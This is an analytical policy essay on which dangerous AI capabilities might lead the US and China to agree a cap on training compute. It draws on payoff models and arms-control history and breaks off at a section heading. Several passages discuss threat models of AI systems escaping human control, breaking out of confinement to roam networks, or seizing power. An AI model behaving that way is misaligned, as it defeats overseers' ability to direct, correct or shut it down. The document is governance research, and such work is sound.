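# Which Dangerous AI Capability Gives Rival States a Shared Interest in Capping AI Training

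## What a training-compute cap is and why it needs a target

A training-compute cap is an agreed limit on the amount of calculation that anyone may use to train a single AI model. Researchers have proposed such a limit as the core of an international agreement on advanced AI. Their proposals usually focus on the United States and China, because companies in those two countries train most of the leading models. No international cap exists.

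People who favour a cap like it because it turns a vague wish, that AI should not become too dangerous, into a number that engineers can measure. But negotiators cannot choose between a high limit and a low one until they agree on the cap's target, meaning the dangerous ability it should prevent. Washington and Beijing may not fear the same abilities.

### Counting the calculation

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that a computer adjusts repeatedly as it processes examples. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a research review by an international group of scientists, describes how developers do this in stages. In pre-training, they feed the model huge amounts of text, images and other material, which occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. In post-training, they refine the model for particular uses, with less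 computation and more human labour. Inference means running the finished model, for instance to answer a question.

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is usually measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is a single calculation, such as one multiplication, on numbers with a decimal point. Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, compare this total to the distance a car has travelled. In this comparison, a chip's performance, in operations per second, is the car's speed. A small cluster of chips running for a year can perform as many operations as a cluster twelve times its size running for a month, so a cap on the total would limit both owners equally.

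Large training runs now use 10^25 FLOP or more, which is ten million billion billion operations. The research organisation Epoch AI puts the largest run it knows of, for xAI's model Grok 4, at about 5×10^26 FLOP. It estimates that the training compute of frontier language models (those at or near the highest capability yet reached) has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. The chip time for one such run costs roughly $500 million, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

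*Verification of Frontier AI*, a UN Scientific Advisory Board brief for diplomats, gives the standard reason for capping compute rather than data or algorithms. Data and algorithms are easy to copy and share, while governments can count, track and withhold chips. Frontier training needs so many chips that they fill large buildings and draw a great deal of power. OpenAI's computing fleet drew 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, according to company figures in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), enough for roughly 1.5 million American homes. One company, TSMC of Taiwan, makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips.

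Concentration is lower further down the chain. Epoch AI estimates that the five largest chip users in its count (OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceXAI) together probably use less than half of the world's AI compute. Inspectors enforcing a training cap would therefore also need to watch many chips that none of these developers uses.

### What the number misses

Governments fear what a model can do, but FLOP measures only the computation used to train it. Researchers have good evidence that capability and training compute are related. Under scaling laws, ten times more training compute tends to improve a model's performance by a predictable amount, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that this pattern has held across six orders of magnitude of model size. But scaling laws predict technical scores, not the scale at which a model will be able to, for example, help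 design a pathogen. Some abilities also appear abruptly. Models became much better at adding large numbers once users prompted them to work step by step, and researchers still disagree about how predictable such jumps are.

The link between training compute and capability has also weakened. According to the same report, earlier gains came largely from size, but since January 2025 they have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use. Ansari (2026) goes further in *Beyond Training*, arguing that training compute no longer determines capability at the frontier. He also points out that governments' legal thresholds so far count training compute but not compute at the time of use.

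Distillation, in which developers train a small "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher", opens another gap in a training-compute cap. *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026) reports that a small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, scored 86% on a set of competition mathematics problems, level with a far larger model that had taken nearly 60,000 times more training compute. That ratio must leave out the compute used to train the teacher. DeepSeek-R1 took about 4×10^24 FLOP, by the estimate that Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) use in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. If the small model's total had included this, the larger model would have needed more than 10^29 FLOP, several hundred times the largest known run. The student therefore depends on a teacher that took far more compute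 to train, and distillation cannot by itself push past the best existing model. It can still spread existing abilities to other models, and a cap on new large runs would do little to stop that.

Algorithms improve, so developers need less compute each year to reach a given level of capability. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, collects estimates of this yearly reduction that range from threefold to sixtyfold. At the low end, a model that needs 10^26 FLOP today would need about 1.2×10^24 in four years. At the high end, the same reduction would take about thirteen months. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) examined how many past improvements researchers could still have found under various compute limits, and concluded that caps alone are unlikely to slow such progress dramatically.

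For these reasons, Pistillo and colleagues want governments to treat a compute threshold as a filter that triggers closer scrutiny. Lawmakers have used it this way. Under the European Union's AI Act, a developer takes on extra duties if its model took more than 10^25 FLOP to train. President Biden's 2023 order required reports above 10^26 FLOP until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Neither rule banned any training. Choosing the right number matters far more for a cap, because a misplaced cap either bans harmless work or lets the dangerous model through, while a misplaced reporting threshold only means that some companies fill in needless forms or a few models go unexamined. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) concedes that limiting large runs is an imprecise way to reduce risk, but defends it as a marginal gain when the stakes are high.

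### Freezing and rolling back

The level of the cap depends on which dangerous capability it is meant to prevent. If that capability would first appear in models of a particular scale, the cap has to be below that scale, with a margin for better algorithms. If nobody has yet trained a model that large, the cap can be set at or near the size of today's largest training runs. This is a freeze, in which everyone keeps the models they have and gives up only larger ones.

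If a model already has the dangerous capability, capping training at today's frontier would not remove the danger. Negotiators would have to set the cap lower, ban new models as capable as those already on sale, and then deal with the existing ones. The last step of this rollback may be beyond any treaty, and Barnett explains why. The weights of the largest openly released models take up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive, and developers routinely save many copies during training. Even an honest government that deleted every copy could not prove it to a rival. And while training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, running it takes only a few chips in a single cluster. Governments would then have to police use, in far more places than they would to police training. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025), an earlier paper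 on which Barnett also worked, likewise concludes that limits on training matter less once dangerous systems exist.

Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose researchers want an international halt, so he has a reason to stress how quickly the option closes. But the argument about copies does not depend on that view, because it follows from the fact that a model is a file.

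AI capabilities would keep rising under a fixed FLOP limit as algorithms improved. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, then after four years the best permitted model would match one trained today with 81 times the limit. To hold capabilities constant, the parties would have to keep lowering the limit or restrict algorithmic research too.

Scher and colleagues, also at the institute, propose both a limit on training and restrictions on research, and their draft falls between a freeze and a rollback. It targets superintelligence, which does not yet exist. But because nobody knows what scale of training would be dangerous, it sets the limit for new runs several hundred times below Grok 4's total training compute, while letting people keep using existing models. A cap aimed at a future capability can therefore still be far below the scale of current training runs. The difference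 between a freeze and a rollback will matter to a government whose companies have spent billions on larger runs.

### The candidate targets

Five dangers come up most often as reasons for a cap.

- Weapons uplift for terrorists. Uplift is the added ability that AI help gives someone trying to do harm. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, covers both non-experts who could make existing chemical or biological weapons with AI help and experts who could make more novel ones.
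- Systems that escape control. People could no longer direct, correct or shut down an AI system, and would have, in the words of *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), "no clear path to regaining control". It could happen against everyone's wishes or because somebody chose to release a highly autonomous system.
- Offensive cyber. An AI system finds weaknesses in software and breaks into networks, for a criminal or for a state. Here the frontier has already moved: the *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* cites Anthropic's Claude Mythos as a system with frontier-level ability in cyber offence.
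- Automated AI research. AI systems do the work of improving AI with little or no human help. The harm is indirect, since faster progress brings the other dangers closer. It would also undermine the cap itself, because such systems could find more efficient training methods through inference alone.
- Superintelligence. This means AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. The Trump administration now uses "super intelligence" as its name for AI in general, so an official statement with that phrase in it may have nothing to do with this danger.

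A training cap low enough to prevent superintelligence would probably also hold back some of the other dangerous capabilities. Scher and colleagues worry most about AI that takes power from people, but they expect that some supporters of a halt will not share that concern. Two states could in principle agree to the same cap for different reasons, but they would then disagree about when to lift it. A state that feared terrorists might be willing to lift the cap once suppliers of dangerous materials screened their customers, while one that feared superintelligence would want proof that someone could control it.

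The United States and China are the most important signatories. Epoch's five leading developers are all American, though its count does not cover Chinese ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* includes DeepSeek-V3.2, Alibaba's Qwen3 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 from China in its list of language models, and Europe has Mistral. Barnett thinks a regime could plausibly grow out of an agreement between Washington and Beijing, with each bringing in its allies. The two countries' leaders reached an understanding on AI in November 2026, but it concerned human control of military decisions and was not written down, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

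### Four tests

Whether rival states could share a target depends on whom the capability would harm, who would gain power from it, whether there is a less burdensome remedy than a cap, and whether a breach can be detected.

If a dangerous AI capability would harm both countries no matter which one built the model, each has a reason to stop its own laboratories as well as the other's. Barnett believes catastrophically dangerous AI is this kind of threat. If the harm would fall mainly on the enemy, the capability looks like a weapon worth having.

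The same AI ability can both endanger and strengthen the state that has it. Barnett expects strong incentives to build very capable models despite the risks, and even stronger incentives for automated research, where the danger is less apparent. The more a state could gain from an ability, the more it gives up by accepting a cap and the more it could gain by cheating.

A cap also blocks useful abilities along with dangerous ones, since a large training run forbidden by treaty might have produced a better medical assistant as well as a better weapons adviser. If filters on a model's answers or better defences would remove most of the danger, a government can adopt them at home without a rival's permission. These measures may not be enough. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds no combination of safeguards perfectly reliable, and Scher and colleagues warn that attackers may get dangerous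 abilities before defenders have hardened vulnerable systems. But a state that believes domestic measures are enough will not accept the greater sacrifice of a cap.

The target also affects how visible the training is. A run of 10^26 FLOP needs chips and power on a scale that intelligence services can look for. A dangerous model that somebody could train on a modest cluster, or distil from an existing one, would leave much less to find. Even for large runs, developers often do not disclose their training compute, and Epoch AI has had to estimate it for some models in China from their scores on public benchmarks. Some chips may also be in military data centres, where neither government is likely to welcome the other's inspectors.

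## When a danger gives two rival states the same interest

Washington and Beijing can fear the same danger without both wanting to cap AI training. Both governments fear pandemics, for example, but neither wants to end air travel to prevent them. Even a cap that both want may collapse, because either could gain by secretly breaking it while the other complies. A lasting cap therefore depends on three conditions: both governments fear the danger, both want a cap because of it, and neither expects to gain by secretly breaking it.

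- Shared fear. Each government believes the capability could do its own country serious harm.
- A shared wish for a cap. Each would rather live under a cap that both sides obey, with its inspections and lost benefits, than in a world where both sides build.
- No temptation to cheat. As long as the other side complies, each does better by complying too.

### Greed and fear

In the prisoner's dilemma, police question two suspects in separate rooms, and each can stay silent or betray the other. Each suspect gets a lighter sentence by betraying, whatever the other does. So both betray, and both serve longer than if both had stayed silent. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) traces the game to two mathematicians at RAND, an American policy research organisation, who developed it in 1950.

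The assurance game, or stag hunt, looks similar but has a different solution. Two hunters can bring down a stag if both stay at their posts, while either alone can catch only a rabbit. A hunter who is sure his partner will stay has no reason to leave, because half a stag is worth more than a rabbit. A hunter who doubts his partner goes after the rabbit, since otherwise he may go home with nothing. Both staying and both leaving are therefore stable outcomes, and which one occurs depends on whether the hunters trust each other.

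*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post by a philosophy teacher on the internet forum LessWrong, finds both a prisoner's dilemma and an assurance game in the history of nuclear weapons. Suppose a state loses 1 by building a bomb but can take 2 from a rival that has none. A state that builds alone then gains 1, and its rival loses 2. If both build, each loses 1. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each state does better by building whatever its rival does, even though both would be better off if neither built. The decision to launch the bombs is an assurance game. If each side can still retaliate after an attack, an attacker might lose 2 by striking first and nothing by refraining, so neither side wants to start. But a side that expects an attack might lose 4 by striking at the same time and 5 by waiting, so the danger is that a false alarm leads it to strike.

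A government in a prisoner's dilemma will cheat even if it trusts its partner completely, so a treaty has to make cheating worse for it than complying. In an assurance game, a government cheats only if it fears that the other side is about to, and good inspections may be enough to reassure it.

### A game of holding and building

Suppose two identical states each choose whether to hold, meaning to keep their training runs under a cap, or to build a model beyond it. Five quantities decide what each of them gets:

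- q is the chance that one state's programme causes a catastrophe.
- L is the loss that each state then suffers, whichever of them caused it.
- S is the strategic gain to a state that builds alone, and the equal loss to its rival.
- B is the civil benefit of building, such as better medicines or higher productivity.
- M is what each state pays for monitoring while the cap lasts, in money and in exposed secrets.

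If both hold, each gets −M.

If one state builds alone, its expected payoff is B + (1−q)S − qL, where q is the probability that something goes wrong. The state gets the civil benefit B for certain, gets the strategic gain S if nothing goes wrong, and suffers the loss L if something does.

The state that holds while its rival builds gets −(1−q)S − qL. It bears the same risk of catastrophe as the builder and falls behind if no catastrophe occurs.

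If both states build, their strategic gains cancel and each gets B − (2q−q²)L. Here 2q−q² is the chance that at least one of the two independent programmes goes wrong, which is 0.19 when q = 0.1.

Two of the conditions can be written as inequalities. Both states want a cap when the danger from two programmes, (2q−q²)L, is greater than the civil benefit B plus the cost of monitoring M. Neither is tempted to break the cap when q(L+S) is greater than B + M + S, where S is the strategic gain. Because S appears only in the second inequality, two identical states can want a cap just as much when the capability brings power as when it does not, yet be far more tempted to cheat.

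The table covers four of the candidate targets, with B = 2 and M = 1 throughout. The numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured these quantities, and only their relative sizes matter.

| Danger | L | S | q | Both hold | Build alone | Hold alone | Both build |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terrorist uplift | 20 | 0 | 0.1 | −1 | 0 | −2 | −1.8 |
| Terrorist uplift, with safeguards | 20 | 0 | 0.02 | −1 | 1.6 | −0.4 | 1.2 |
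| Uncontrollable systems | 100 | 5 | 0.1 | −1 | −3.5 | −14.5 | −17 |
| Automated AI research | 100 | 30 | 0.1 | −1 | 19 | −37 | −17 |
| Superintelligence | 100 | 60 | 0.1 | −1 | 46 | −64 | −17 |
| Superintelligence, higher risk | 100 | 60 | 0.5 | −1 | −18 | −80 | −73 |

Terrorist uplift has the smallest loss in the table, assuming that an attack with AI-designed weapons would be terrible but would leave both states standing. Its S is zero because neither government gains power over the other when a terrorist learns to make a pathogen. With q at 0.1, both building gives −1.8 against −1 for the cap, so both states prefer a cap, but by less than a point. Each could still gain a point by cheating, since it would keep the civil benefit and avoid the cost of monitoring. Now suppose that companies and governments adopt safeguards that cut q to 0.02. Both building then gives +1.2, so the two states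 do better without a cap, even though both still fear terrorists. The break-even point is a q of about 0.08, so the safeguards can be far from perfect.

Uncontrollable systems best meet all three conditions. S is small here on the assumption that a system nobody can direct makes a poor weapon. Building alone gives a state −3.5, which is worse than the −1 it gets if both comply. If its rival did build, the state would still do better by complying (−14.5) than by building too (−17). A second programme would recover 4.5 points of lost advantage and add 2 of civil benefit, but it would also add 9 points of expected catastrophe. A government with these payoffs would therefore accept a cap even if it did not trust its rival.

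With automated AI research, the two states want a cap exactly as much as they do with uncontrollable systems, since the payoff when both build is again −17. But S is now 30, because a country whose AI improves its own AI could pull ahead in many fields at once. Building alone gives a state 19. If its rival builds, the state gets −17 by building and −37 by holding. Each state does better by building, whatever the other does, so this is a prisoner's dilemma.

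At the same q, superintelligence is still a prisoner's dilemma, but with a bigger prize. A lone builder gets 46, which is 47 points more than it would get by complying. Raising q to 0.5 turns the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game. A lone builder then gets −18, so a state that trusts its rival to comply will comply too. But if the rival builds, building (−73) is better than complying (−80).

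Detection can also remove the incentive to cheat. Suppose a rival that detects cheating starts building too, so the cheater gets the payoff for both building instead of the payoff for building alone. Cheating on automated research is then no longer worthwhile once the chance of detection exceeds about 56%. For superintelligence at q = 0.1, the threshold is about 75%. Both figures assume that the rival finds out in time to catch up, and it may have less time when the prize is bigger.

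### The same target, two beliefs

Nobody knows the true value of q, so governments act on their estimates of it. With these numbers, a government no longer gains by building superintelligence alone once it puts q above about 0.39. The threshold is about 0.25 for automated research and about 0.08 for uncontrollable systems. The last result is the most encouraging in the table, but it is fragile, because a government that puts the risk of losing control at 0.05 expects to gain 1.75 by building alone and is back in a prisoner's dilemma.

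The game between two governments can therefore change while the target of a cap stays the same. A convincing accident, a better scientific test or a run of reassuring results could move them from one game to the other without changing anyone's arsenal.

In this game, one optimistic government is enough to undo an agreement. Suppose one government puts the risk from superintelligence at 0.5 and the other at 0.1. The optimist expects a payoff of 46 from building alone, so it is strongly tempted to build. The pessimist would hold back if it could trust the optimist to do the same. Because it can't, it prefers the −73 it expects if both build to the −80 it expects if only the optimist does. Both therefore build, although both would have preferred the cap.

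Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, give reasons to expect governments' estimates to be too low. Policymakers have no experience of superintelligence and may dismiss it as science fiction. If developers seem to have succeeded in making AI pursue the goals they intend, everyone may relax too soon, much as decades without nuclear war have encouraged people to believe that deterrence will always work. But Rendall and colleagues also point out that a government that thinks superintelligence is a fantasy is less likely to start a war to stop it. In the game, such a government puts both q and S near zero, so it sees no reason to race or to accept a cap.

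The LessWrong post reaches nearly the same threshold using a slightly different game. Without civil benefits and monitoring costs, the temptation to build alone disappears when q exceeds S/(S+L). That means a risk above 50% if a catastrophe is as bad as winning is good, above 10% if it is nine times as bad, and above 1% if it is ninety-nine times as bad. The philosopher finds ninety-nine plausible, since a catastrophe here means losing control of the future and probably extinction. A reader objected in the comments that winning might be at least as good as a catastrophe is bad, and that an individual leader might see superintelligence as the difference between dying of old age and living almost forever. The philosopher replied that few government decision-makers are thinking about life extension. That is probably right for now, but the threshold depends heavily on the ratio of L to S, which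 nobody can measure. In the table, L is less than twice S for superintelligence, a far more cautious assumption than the post's.

The two games also differ in whether a second programme adds risk. In the post, only the winner's AI matters, so a second programme adds none, and a state whose rival is building always has a reason to build too. The philosopher concedes that this changes if a loser's system could also cause the catastrophe, in which case pausing can be the best choice whatever the rival does. The row for uncontrollable systems describes such a case. Whether a state should pause when its rival is already building depends on whether two dangerous programmes are worse than one.

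In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) derive an assurance game, which they call a trust dilemma, from the assumptions used to justify racing. People who want the United States to race assume that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and that states are rational and put survival first. Katzke and Futerman argue that, on those assumptions, a race would raise the risk of war between great powers, of losing control of the AI and of undermining liberal democracy. The argument is strongest against people who already hold those assumptions. A government that expects the military advantage but puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.1 remains in a prisoner's dilemma, unless it counts the risk of war as a large additional drawback of building. It may well do so, since a rival would have every reason to stop it.

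### RAND's race model

Abraham and colleagues at RAND use a game to study the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can substitute for human thinking on most or all tasks of economic or military importance. In their game, two countries each choose either a baseline pace or an accelerated pace that gives less priority to reducing risk, and exactly one of them gets AGI first.

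W is the value of being first, and R is the value to the runner-up, who still benefits by adopting the technology later. If both countries choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower one still wins with probability x, which is below one half. If either accelerates, both suffer a harm c when AGI arrives, representing misuse, loss of control or conflict between great powers.

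The result is a single comparison. The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma when

(0.5 − x)(W − R) > c

and in a coordination game, which here has the same structure as the assurance game, when the inequality runs the other way. The left side is what a country expects to gain by accelerating while its rival does not. If being first is worth 100 more than being second, and a cautious country still wins 20% of the time against a reckless one, accelerating is worth 30, and only a shared cost above 30 removes the temptation. If caution costs less speed and x is 0.4, a shared cost above 10 is enough. So negotiators have more to work with than the fear of catastrophe. They can also reduce the penalty for being careful, or make second place more attractive by sharing the benefits.

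This does not transfer neatly to a compute cap. In RAND's game, AGI arrives whatever the two countries do, so an agreement makes it safer, while a cap is supposed to prevent a dangerous capability from arriving at all. The game also assumes that the shared harm is the same whether one country accelerates or both do. Abraham and colleagues therefore find that a country always wants to accelerate if it expects its rival to, but the row for uncontrollable systems contradicts this. They list the equal-harm assumption among those that future work could change.

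They also let the two countries choose repeatedly. Repetition can support cooperation because players who will meet again can punish cheating, but once AGI arrives there is no next round in which to punish anyone. So in the repeated game, each round has a probability p that AGI does not arrive, and until it does the countries collect interim returns from ordinary progress. Those returns count p/(1−p) times as much as the final payoff, which is nineteen times as much if the chance of AGI in each round is 5%, and equally if it is 50%.

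When AGI is far off, two countries can keep cooperating if they earn more along the way when both are careful than when both rush, because each can threaten to accelerate permanently if the other does. As AGI gets closer, that threat weakens and the final prize outweighs the earnings along the way. An agreement may therefore be easiest to keep while the danger still seems remote, which is also when governments are least likely to think they need one. Careful development also may not earn more in the meantime, since companies with better models attract more customers and investment.

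Abraham and colleagues conclude that rival states can cooperate only if they agree on the risks and can verify each other's conduct. Punishment works only if a country can detect that its rival has stopped cooperating, and in a coordination game each side needs evidence that the other is holding back. Root (2026) models a series of such games in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, also for RAND. The last adds cumulative risks from misuse, misaligned systems and proliferation, which Root finds could create conditions for cooperation.

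### When knowing more makes a race worse

RAND's game leaves out a drawback of verification because both of its countries already know everything relevant about each other. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) covers the case where they do not.

Each of the two states in the model has some research capability and chooses how much of it to devote to safety. This reduces its performance in the race by the same amount. The winner deploys the technology, and its chance of avoiding a disaster equals its level of safety. Winning without a disaster is worth 1, and a disaster is worth 0 to both states. If the rival wins without a disaster, the loser gets a payoff between 0 and 1, which shrinks as the two states become more hostile. Under maximum hostility this payoff is 0, so a state regards its rival's safe victory as no better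 than a disaster.

Decisiveness, the other important quantity, measures how reliably a small lead in performance turns into victory. With a decisiveness of 1, a state that is ahead by 0.1 wins about 52% of the time, because luck matters more than skill. With a decisiveness of 50, it wins more than 99% of the time.

Emery-Xu and colleagues find that more decisive races are usually more dangerous, because giving up a little safety greatly improves a state's chance of winning. States compete less if they learn that their capabilities are far apart, but cut safety drastically to get ahead if they learn that they are close. Overall, the race is safer when capabilities are public than when they are private, except when decisiveness is high.

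That exception matters for a cap on superintelligence, where a small lead might well decide the outcome. Inspections would show each side roughly how far the other had progressed. This would do no harm while the cap lasted. But if the cap broke down between two near-equals in a highly decisive race, these results imply that both would take greater risks, knowing how close they were, than if they had been guessing. Uncertainty can also encourage risk-taking. Emery-Xu and colleagues partly blame American uncertainty about Germany's progress for the priority given to speed over safety in the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb. Had the Americans known that Germany was far behind, they would have had a reason to slow down.

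They also find that a race becomes more dangerous when safety depends heavily on how the eventual loser behaves. Each state then bears only part of the consequences of its own carelessness and hopes the other will be careful. Terrorist uplift may fit this pattern, because a country that leads in AI can protect its own models and still suffer from a pathogen that someone designed with the runner-up's models.

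### Five problems for two rivals

Neither RAND's race model nor that of Emery-Xu and colleagues distinguishes between kinds of catastrophe. Other RAND researchers have approached the question from that side. Mitre (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, told a US Senate subcommittee that AGI might

- provide a sudden "wonder weapon", such as an ability to find weaknesses in an enemy's networks that amounts to a crippling first cyber strike;
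- shift the balance of power more gradually, as armed forces adopt it on a large scale;
- act as a "malicious mentor" that guides non-experts through the steps of making dangerous weapons;
- become an independent actor, for instance by breaking out of its confinement and operating across computer networks;
- cause instability simply because countries and companies are racing to get it.

In a paper RAND published in August 2025, Michael Chase and William Marcellino examine the incentives for conflict, competition or cooperation that these five problems create for the United States and China. They think some cooperation would probably help both countries avoid the worst outcomes, but that it will not happen without deliberate diplomacy.

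The payoffs above suggest which of the five dangers give the two states a shared interest. A wonder weapon and a shift in the balance of power are both nearly all S, the gain that one side makes at the other's expense, so they push the states to compete. The malicious mentor offers neither state an advantage, so both can cooperate against it, although not necessarily through a cap. The independent actor combines a large L with a small S, which is the best combination for an agreement. Instability results from the race, so it can give governments a reason to want an agreement, but it is not a capability that a cap could target.

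Mitre's own examples show a difficulty with any such division. His wonder weapon is a system that is extremely good at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, and his independent actor is a system with advanced programming skills that breaks out and roams the networks. These could easily be the same system. A general will think of the first example, and a safety researcher will think of the second. If Beijing and Washington have to assign one value of S to one training run, the general's value may well prevail.

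### Firms, elections and unequal states

All of these games treat a state as one decision-maker, but the companies that train frontier models and their investors have preferences of their own. Abraham and colleagues assume that governments steer the firms, but Mitre told the senators that one challenge of AGI is that governments are not the ones developing it. A company keeps much of the benefit of a new model and bears only a fraction of the damage if it goes wrong. If a company counts only a tenth of L in the row for uncontrollable systems, building alone is worth 5.5 to the company but −3.5 to the state. So a government could sincerely want to comply with a cap and still have to force its own companies to obey.

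Domestic politics can also change the payoffs. A president who puts the risk from superintelligence at 50% may give way to one who puts it at 10%, and a rival who expects this will give less weight to the first president's signature. Public opinion, however, might push toward a cap. The LessWrong post cites a February 2026 Pew Research Center survey in which 63% of Americans said AI was advancing too quickly and 2% said too slowly. The people in military and intelligence agencies who would bear the burden of monitoring are seldom the ones who would get credit for a treaty.

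The two states also differ from each other. Suppose the leader in automated AI research expects to stay ahead even if both countries build, and values that remaining edge at 20. Both building is then worth +3 to the leader, compared with −1 for a cap, so the two states no longer both want a cap. For the state that is behind, both building is worth −37, and it wants a cap more than ever. *The IAEA Solution* analyses a race between a leader and a laggard and describes one possible remedy, a self-enforcing pact in which the laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. When the rewards of being ahead are high, whether such a pact can prevent a race depends on the size of the gap between the two.

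Describing the situation as a single choice between holding and building also reduces years of decisions to one. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, divides the approach to AGI into four phases (CNAS 2026): both countries are pursuing it, one is on the verge, one has it and the other does not, and finally both do. The choices and risks differ between phases, and the phases may blur if nobody can tell when AGI has arrived.

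Besides holding or building, a rival that thinks it is losing could sabotage or attack the other side's data centres. Rendall and colleagues doubt either nuclear power would go to war over activity that looks harmless. But they think a government might risk war to keep its rival from gaining a decisive advantage, especially if the rival's AI were visibly improving itself. Adding such an attack to the table would make building alone less attractive in the last three rows, where the prize is largest. It would also make those races more dangerous for everyone else.

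## Which weapons states have agreed to give up

In the game between two states, a large strategic gain makes cheating tempting even when both states want the cap. We can check whether real governments behave this way by looking at the history of arms control. If they do, states should have given up the weapons they could do without and kept the ones that win wars. NIPP (2026), an American defence policy institute, expects rivals to behave this way and ridicules the idea that hostile governments would limit "the capabilities they deem critical to their political goals".

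The record partly supports this view, but rivals have also limited weapons their survival depended on, and have failed to limit others that both sides would have been safer without.

### Value, horror and feasibility

In *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, Scharre and Lamberth (2022) review attempts to restrict weapons, from ancient Hindu laws against poisoned arrows to the 2008 ban on cluster munitions, and ask why some worked. They build on Sean Watts and Rebecca Crootof, who each listed factors that make a weapon easier or harder to restrict. Both found that effective weapons are the hardest to restrict.

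Scharre and Lamberth reduce these factors to two, desirability and feasibility. Desirability is how much states want a restriction. States weigh a weapon's military value, which counts most, against its "horribleness", which includes cruel injuries, harm to civilians and danger to political stability. Feasibility depends on whether the rule is clear, whether armed forces can obey it, whether states can check on one another, and how many states must take part.

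Their summary table lists 44 attempts. On a generous reading of its verdicts, 26 wholly or largely succeeded, and three had mixed or partial success. Three held for years and then collapsed, three were short-lived, and six failed. The outcomes of the three oldest are unknown.

This success rate is a poor guide to the chances of a new treaty, because the table leaves out weapons that nobody tried to limit, and Scharre and Lamberth call arms control the exception. The table also doesn't record military value, so it can't be used to calculate how well value predicts failure. The argument that value predicts failure rests on their reading of individual cases, which may be biased by hindsight, because it is easy to conclude that a weapon was never much use once armies have stopped using it.

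The failures mostly involve useful weapons, such as submarines, bombers and the crossbow. In 1139 a church council banned using the crossbow against Christians, but it was widely used by the end of the century. Five of the six failures, however, were rules about how to use a weapon in war, when the pressure to break them is greatest. A compute cap would instead restrict development in peacetime.

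Japan gave up guns, a useful weapon, for about 250 years. In 1607 its new military government ordered all gunsmiths to move to one city, and soon afterwards it began paying them salaries whether or not they made guns. Output fell to a few hundred guns a year at most. The government had just ended a long civil war, so it had little need for guns itself, and it controlled every producer, so it could stop anyone else from getting them. The United States and China don't have that kind of control over each other.

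### Poison gas and nuclear weapons

The 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention bans the development, production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons, while nine states have nuclear weapons. Horror does not explain the difference, because nuclear weapons cause more suffering than poison gas, kill more civilians and do more lasting damage. Scharre and Lamberth argue that states treat the two differently because nuclear weapons are militarily effective in a way that gas is not.

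Gas still has some military value. The threat of it forces soldiers into masks, which make it harder to see, breathe and shoot straight. But if the enemy replies with gas, both armies fight in masks and neither gains an advantage. The 1925 Geneva Protocol banned the use of gas in war, but Britain, France and the Soviet Union declared that it would no longer bind them if another state broke it. Nazi Germany murdered people with gas on a vast scale but never used it against powers that could retaliate in kind. Bashar al-Assad used it on Syrians who had no gas to retaliate with.

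Fear of retaliation discourages governments from using nuclear weapons, but it also gives them a reason to keep them, because a state that disarmed would be vulnerable to a rival that had hidden a few warheads. A government that expects superintelligence to be decisive will think about it in the same way.

Even so, most states have forgone nuclear weapons. When the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970, many people expected 25 to 30 nuclear-armed states within a few decades. The treaty let five powers keep their weapons and offered the other members access to civil nuclear power and some assurance that their neighbours would abstain too. So a very useful weapon can be worth giving up if a state's likely enemies also go without it, although India, Pakistan and Israel never signed the treaty.

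### Biological weapons

In November 1969 President Nixon renounced biological weapons and ordered the destruction of the American stockpile. His government had concluded that they had little military use. American field trials had suggested that a cloud of germs could infect people over a wide area, but germs take days to make soldiers ill and the wind can carry them to the wrong people, so a commander cannot plan an attack around them. The United States already had nuclear weapons to deter or answer any attack, and it did not want to show poorer states a cheap route to mass killing.

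The Biological Weapons Convention followed in 1972. It banned the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons but did not provide for inspections. A state that suspected a breach could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, then expanded its biological weapons programme, partly through a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than sixty people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, but in 1992 President Yeltsin of Russia admitted that the military had caused the outbreak.

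Scharre and Lamberth's rating of the convention as "generally successful, with some exceptions" is too generous for the two superpowers. The United States had already given up the weapon before the treaty existed, and the Soviet Union kept its program going afterwards. The convention may have done more to discourage other states, but each superpower acted on its own view of what the weapon was worth, and the two disagreed.

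NIPP complains that the United States often keeps honouring agreements after its opponents have stopped, to protect the negotiating process. In this case the United States lost little by holding back, because it did not think it needed the weapon. A government that stopped its companies from training larger models while a rival secretly carried on would lose far more.

### Capping weapons that states want to keep

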